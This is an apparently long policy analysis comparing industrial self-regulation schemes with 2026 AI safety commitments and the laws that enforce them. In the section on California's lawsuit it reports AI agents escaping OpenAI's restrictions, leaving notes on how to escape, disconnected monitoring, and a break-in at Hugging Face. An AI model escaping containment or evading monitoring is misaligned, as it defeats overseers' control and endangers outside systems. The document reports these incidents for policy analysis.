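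The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its pollution, but they didn't require it to keep pollution below any particular level. Auditors under the 2026 White House Accord will have a similar task if they check only whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. Such audits may still reduce pollution. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification, and in both, certified plants cut pollution more than others did. Certification also had less left to change in the chemical industry, because by 2002 the law covered 75% of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988.

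### A government target with no penalty

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary scheme that, unlike Responsible Care, had numerical targets anyone could check. The 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995.

Economists still disagree about whether 33/50 worked. Vidovic and two colleagues list five studies that consider voluntary programmes of this kind effective, including one by Khanna and Damon from 1999, and several that find 33/50 made no difference. Two of these three researchers wrote some of the sceptical studies.

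The program's clear target made it easy to see that pollution had fallen, but it is hard to tell why, in large part because the agency measured progress from 1988, three years before it invited any companies to join. Companies therefore got credit for cuts they had already made. Governments were also phasing out two of the chemicals by law because they damaged the ozone layer.

Other governments have attached rewards or threats to voluntary schemes. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which companies certified as "clean" can delay inspections and possible fines. They add that regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules to persuade companies to join.

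### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best-known success is in American nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which it wrote with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. About every two years, a team that includes experts from other power companies visits each plant. The team watches the crew handle simulated emergencies and judges the plant against standards often stricter than the law. It scores the plant from 1 to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive in person. The industry's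 mutual insurer also reads the reports, and the results affect companies' premiums.

If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO raises it with the chief executive, then with the board. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO wrote that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns.

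In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. But the evidence is in one respect weaker than it is for the chemical industry, because every nuclear operator joined INPO and researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout, and companies had their own reasons to want reactors that ran more often.

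People also disagree about what made INPO work. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) attributes its success to chief executives' participation and tough private reviews, not penalties or federal power. King and Lenox put more weight on the regulator, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice took its own findings to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The blogger Jack Devanney, who has a low opinion of the NRC, credits insurance. He argues that under the Price-Anderson Act the plants in effect insure one another, so each company pays for the others' carelessness.

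The chemical industry's experience suggests that the first explanation isn't enough on its own. Responsible Care also had chief executives sign reports and press each other in meetings to do better, but its members' pollution didn't improve. INPO held similar meetings, but its members knew that an insurer and a regulator backed them.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission considered whether offshore drilling should have a self-governing body like the nuclear industry's INPO. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, the commission concluded that neither the industry nor government oversight would reduce risk enough alone.

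The commission's account of BP, which operated the well, also shows how safety measurements can mislead. BP boasted that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. During that time, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI developer could likewise report fewer everyday failures without becoming any less likely to cause a disaster.

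### Four conditions, applied to AI

The schemes differ on four points that could explain why some changed behaviour more than others.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | US nuclear power | AI developers, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None required; companies graded themselves | Teams from INPO and other companies, about every two years | Outside tests and reviews by permission; Accord auditors due by 31 December |
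| Real sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Higher insurance costs, suspension, action by the NRC | No penalty in the main pledges; fines under some state laws |
| Shared damage from one failure | Strong for reputation | Strong for reputation and money | Some for reputation |
| Credible threat of law | Growing regulation | A regulator that can close a plant | State laws and occasional federal orders, but no comprehensive federal law |

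The AI industry has made the most progress on inspection, but it falls far short of INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body. INPO has about 375 staff and expected to borrow about 650 more people from the industry for short visits in 2025. By comparison, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

INPO keeps its reports secret, which counts against the view that AI audits must be public to be useful. It argues that plant staff speak frankly only because outsiders won't see what they say. That may be true, but people with power over the company still read the results. INPO also has to make sure that the NRC hears about any violation of federal rules that a company fails to report. The Accord's published terms give its auditors no such duty. An AI company could keep its audit confidential and still face pressure if it had to send a copy to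 an insurer or regulator.

The main AI pledges are weakest on sanctions, because they set no penalties. King and Lenox note that a trade association can't easily impose them, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. They conclude that punishment probably has to come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or independent certifiers. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most firms may comply only if someone forces the few free riders to do the same.

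AI developers share some of the damage from one another's mistakes, but not all of it. The Hugging Face break-in put both OpenAI and other developers under scrutiny. But a developer can also win customers from a disgraced rival, and it doesn't pay for the rival's mistakes through a common insurer. The chemical companies also shared a bad reputation, but that wasn't enough to make members cut pollution faster.

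The federal order against Anthropic's Fable 5 wasn't tied to any promise, unlike the kind of threat that supported INPO. Developers therefore had no particular reason to expect that keeping or breaking their promises would affect whether they faced such an order.

In some ways, the comparison with nuclear power makes self-regulation look more promising for AI than it is. Both industries have few companies, which makes cheating easier to notice. The United States had 26 nuclear utilities when World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported on the oil commission's findings, and six companies signed the Accord. But nuclear companies faced little competition when they founded INPO, so an engineer from another utility posed no great commercial threat, as an OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic would. INPO's improvements also took more than two decades, and reactors changed slowly in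 that time, while new AI models are released within weeks of each other.

AI also lacks the records that made the chemical research possible. Chemical companies had to report their emissions every year, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody has an equivalent count of how often AI models escape their restrictions, and the worst harms that developers worry about have never happened. Chemical and nuclear companies built their schemes after seeing what a failure looked like at Bhopal and Three Mile Island. AI developers are trying to build theirs before a disaster, which is wiser but gives each of them less reason to accept an inspector with real power.

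## How a voluntary promise acquires legal force

An AI developer can face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary commitment. A regulator may treat the broken promise as deception. A legislature may require companies to write and follow safety frameworks, or to undergo audits. A government may also let companies show that they meet a legal duty by following a voluntary code.

| Route | What triggers action | Who enforces | What a breach can cost |
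|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | A public statement that misleads customers | FTC and state attorneys general | Usually an FTC order on future conduct; in California also $2,500 per violation |
| Framework law | A missing framework, or one the company doesn't follow | California's attorney general; New York from January 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Audit law | A yearly deadline, in Illinois from 2028 | The state | Bad findings can become evidence of deception or of a broken framework |
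| Code tied to a law | A breach of the EU's AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements mislead customers, even if no law required the company to make them. Under the FTC Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. If a developer advertises that outsiders test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested, the FTC could bring a case even without a law on AI testing.

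Many safety promises would be harder to use this way. Few ChatGPT subscribers read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before paying, and phrases like "as appropriate" make it easier for a company's lawyers to argue that it kept its promise. Most of the 2026 Accord has the same problem, because its signers wrote about what companies "should" do. But it would be easy to make a case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor by the December deadline.

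The usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, in which the company agrees to stop the practice and accept some supervision. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can fine one that breaks an order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The order made a loose promise enforceable by fines, but the penalty came seven years later, which is a long time in AI development.

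The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each (PYMNTS, *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*). It wants marketing materials and records of safety incidents and safeguards (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Investigators would need both for a deception case, because they have to compare what a company told people with what it did.

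The subpoenas are the latest known step. When the inquiry became public, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House task force that is setting dates for the Accord with the companies. Serving on it may help him learn more about the companies, but it may also make him less willing to sue them.

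### California's case against OpenAI

States have their own laws against deception, and California has gone further than the FTC. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told the company in a letter that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal restrictions and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

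California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and demanded documents, then sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have been minor; the state complains that OpenAI won't give details of them all.

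Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted ten misleading statements, each defendant would owe $25,000, but if it counted 400,000 misled customers separately, each would owe $1 billion.

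OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. Its spokesman pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The first point may help against the nuisance claim, if it shows that OpenAI took as much care as anyone could. It doesn't answer the deception claim, because a company that can't contain its models can still avoid claiming that it does. No court has ruled on either claim.

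The deception claim shows how a voluntary promise can gain legal force without anyone planning it, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had never described its test environments, the state would have had fewer statements to quote against it. The nuisance claim and the law's ban on unfair practices reduce the advantage of promising less, since neither depends on a company having made a promise.

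Bonta also bound OpenAI more directly. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a blog post summarising a Politico report. Because OpenAI needed the state's clearance, the state could ask for enforceable commitments in return, which governments rarely have the bargaining power to do with a developer.

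Private groups are suing more companies under the same law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology". They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's warning to investors, in its share-sale documents, that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, and they must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main fear is a future disaster.

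### A duty to follow a framework

California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, removes the need to show that anyone was misled. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation of either duty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. Developers must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks, though PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

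California's SB 53 gives a company's framework legal force, including its loopholes. The state could now seek a penalty if OpenAI ignored its rule on halting development of a Critical model, but OpenAI decides when a model counts as Critical. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes any material change and a short explanation within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause after SB 53 took effect.

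Legislators softened the bill before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also removed risk assessments of models that companies use internally from the public reports, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. Developers now send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. This is still an improvement on the main voluntary commitments, which contain no specific rule on internal use.

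The penalty is small for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law can still influence a company through bad publicity, customers' reactions and the cost of answering investigators, but the fine alone won't make a delay of several weeks worthwhile.

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first public accusation under the law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The group couldn't sue, because only the attorney general can bring a case under the law.

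When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the title page of his complaint cited the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. He could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 under the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful practices. But OpenAI's own lobbying suggests that SB 53 is weak on this kind of incident. In late summer the company asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It would have had no reason to ask for this if the law already clearly required it.

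New York's RAISE Act will give the state's attorney general powers similar to those of California's in January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

### A duty to submit to an audit

Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. They will then no longer be free to postpone an audit when they expect bad news, as a company can when it has only promised to hire an auditor.

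Requiring an audit by law doesn't determine what the auditor checks, so a compulsory audit could turn out to be as undemanding as the chemical industry's certification. It can still uncover facts that other enforcers can use. If an audit showed that a company had skipped a promised test, an attorney general could bring a case against the company for violating its framework or for deception.

California also passed laws about AI auditors in 2026. A state can set rules for audits without making them compulsory, such as who qualifies as an auditor and which business ties with the audited company are acceptable. Such rules would also help with the Accord, because its six signatories are hiring auditors now, more than a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

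### A code that helps companies show compliance

The European Union started with the legal duty and added the voluntary code afterwards. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it describes this duty only in general terms. The code of practice sets out detailed steps. A developer that signs and follows the code can use that as evidence that it has met its duty, while one that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

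Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about 11 days' sales. One violation in California could cost the same company 26 minutes' sales. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

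The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, not the code. A signatory that skips a step in the code loses its easiest defence, but it can still argue that it controlled the risk by another method. Meta, which did not sign, faces the same maximum fine. The code is therefore voluntary in a narrower sense than the Accord, because a company that rejects the code's methods must still comply with the Act. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers another reason to sign.

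The code also reduces the incentive to promise as little as possible. Under SB 53, a developer that commits to little in its framework has less to violate, whereas in Europe it may fail to meet its duty if its safeguards are weak, whatever its own documents contain. But this depends on the AI Office having the staff and confidence to disagree with a company about its own model, and the office has had the power to impose fines for only four months.

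### Bills in Congress

A federal law could apply one set of duties to every American developer. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a draft that would have done so and overridden state AI laws. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

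On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a narrower bill that would have required advanced models to have an emergency off switch controlled by the company. He asked for unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Better drafting could fix the problem of scope that Paul raised, for instance by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

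Another bill had support from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it well-intentioned but objected in Reuters' *I'm not a doomer* that much of it dealt with disclosing incidents after they happened. He wanted Congress to set safety standards by the end of the year.

The wider talks had stalled by the day of the Accord, 29 September, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By 1 October a Republican objection had also blocked Warner's own AI safety bill, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). One objection doesn't show that most senators opposed either bill. But to get past an objection, supporters need time for a full debate and vote, and the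 Senate's leaders control that time.

### Whether promises hasten law or delay it

Voluntary promises could make it easier to pass laws by showing legislators what is feasible, but they could also delay laws by making them look unnecessary. Both effects can occur at once, and nobody can observe what Congress or California would have done if companies had promised nothing.

The content of the laws is the best evidence that promises help. California ordered companies to publish and follow the kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI had been writing since 2023 and that other developers promised at Seoul in 2024. Legislators could hardly have relied on companies' frameworks if no company had written one. Promises may also have helped at the federal level, where President Biden imposed reporting duties three months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, though President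 Trump later revoked those duties.

A company that already pays for a safeguard has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay for it too. OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring at considerable cost when it asked California to amend its AI law to make monitoring compulsory. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* pointed out that OpenAI didn't commit to monitoring models during training if the amendment failed. The request could therefore have been a sincere attempt to raise the minimum for everyone, an attempt to steer legislators towards something OpenAI already did, or both.

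The evidence that voluntary promises delay legislation comes mainly from lobbying. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and opposed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, later that year. The governor vetoed that bill, which was stricter than SB 53, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. He added, "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." This shows that developers made promises while resisting laws, but not that the promises persuaded any legislator to vote no.

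The signing of the Accord can't have caused the Senate talks to stall, because Semafor reported the stall early that morning, before the ceremony. The Accord looks like a clearer case of delay because President Trump celebrated self-policing the same day, and expectations of a deal might have contributed to the stall. However, the Republicans who explained their reluctance mostly talked about limited government, the economy and the breadth of the bills. Representative Roger Williams came closest to the delay argument when he told Reuters that Congress should "start out by letting the private sector see how they can compete", but he didn't cite a particular promise either.

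The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have affected the timing of legal action more than any promise did. The state attorneys general wrote their letter within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, and the Senate bills and OpenAI's request to California followed within about two months. Promises had more influence on what officials could demand than on when they acted. But a law that adopts the companies' standards will also adopt their vague thresholds and lack of pass marks.

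Companies could still use a federal law to weaken the state laws. In 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and 36 attorneys general from both parties later opposed a similar proposal in a defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. It might be worth giving up SB 53 for a federal duty of care with the power to block models, but not for a federal law that required only incident reports, because companies would then no longer have to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer's position on whether federal law should override state laws is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its general support for regulation.
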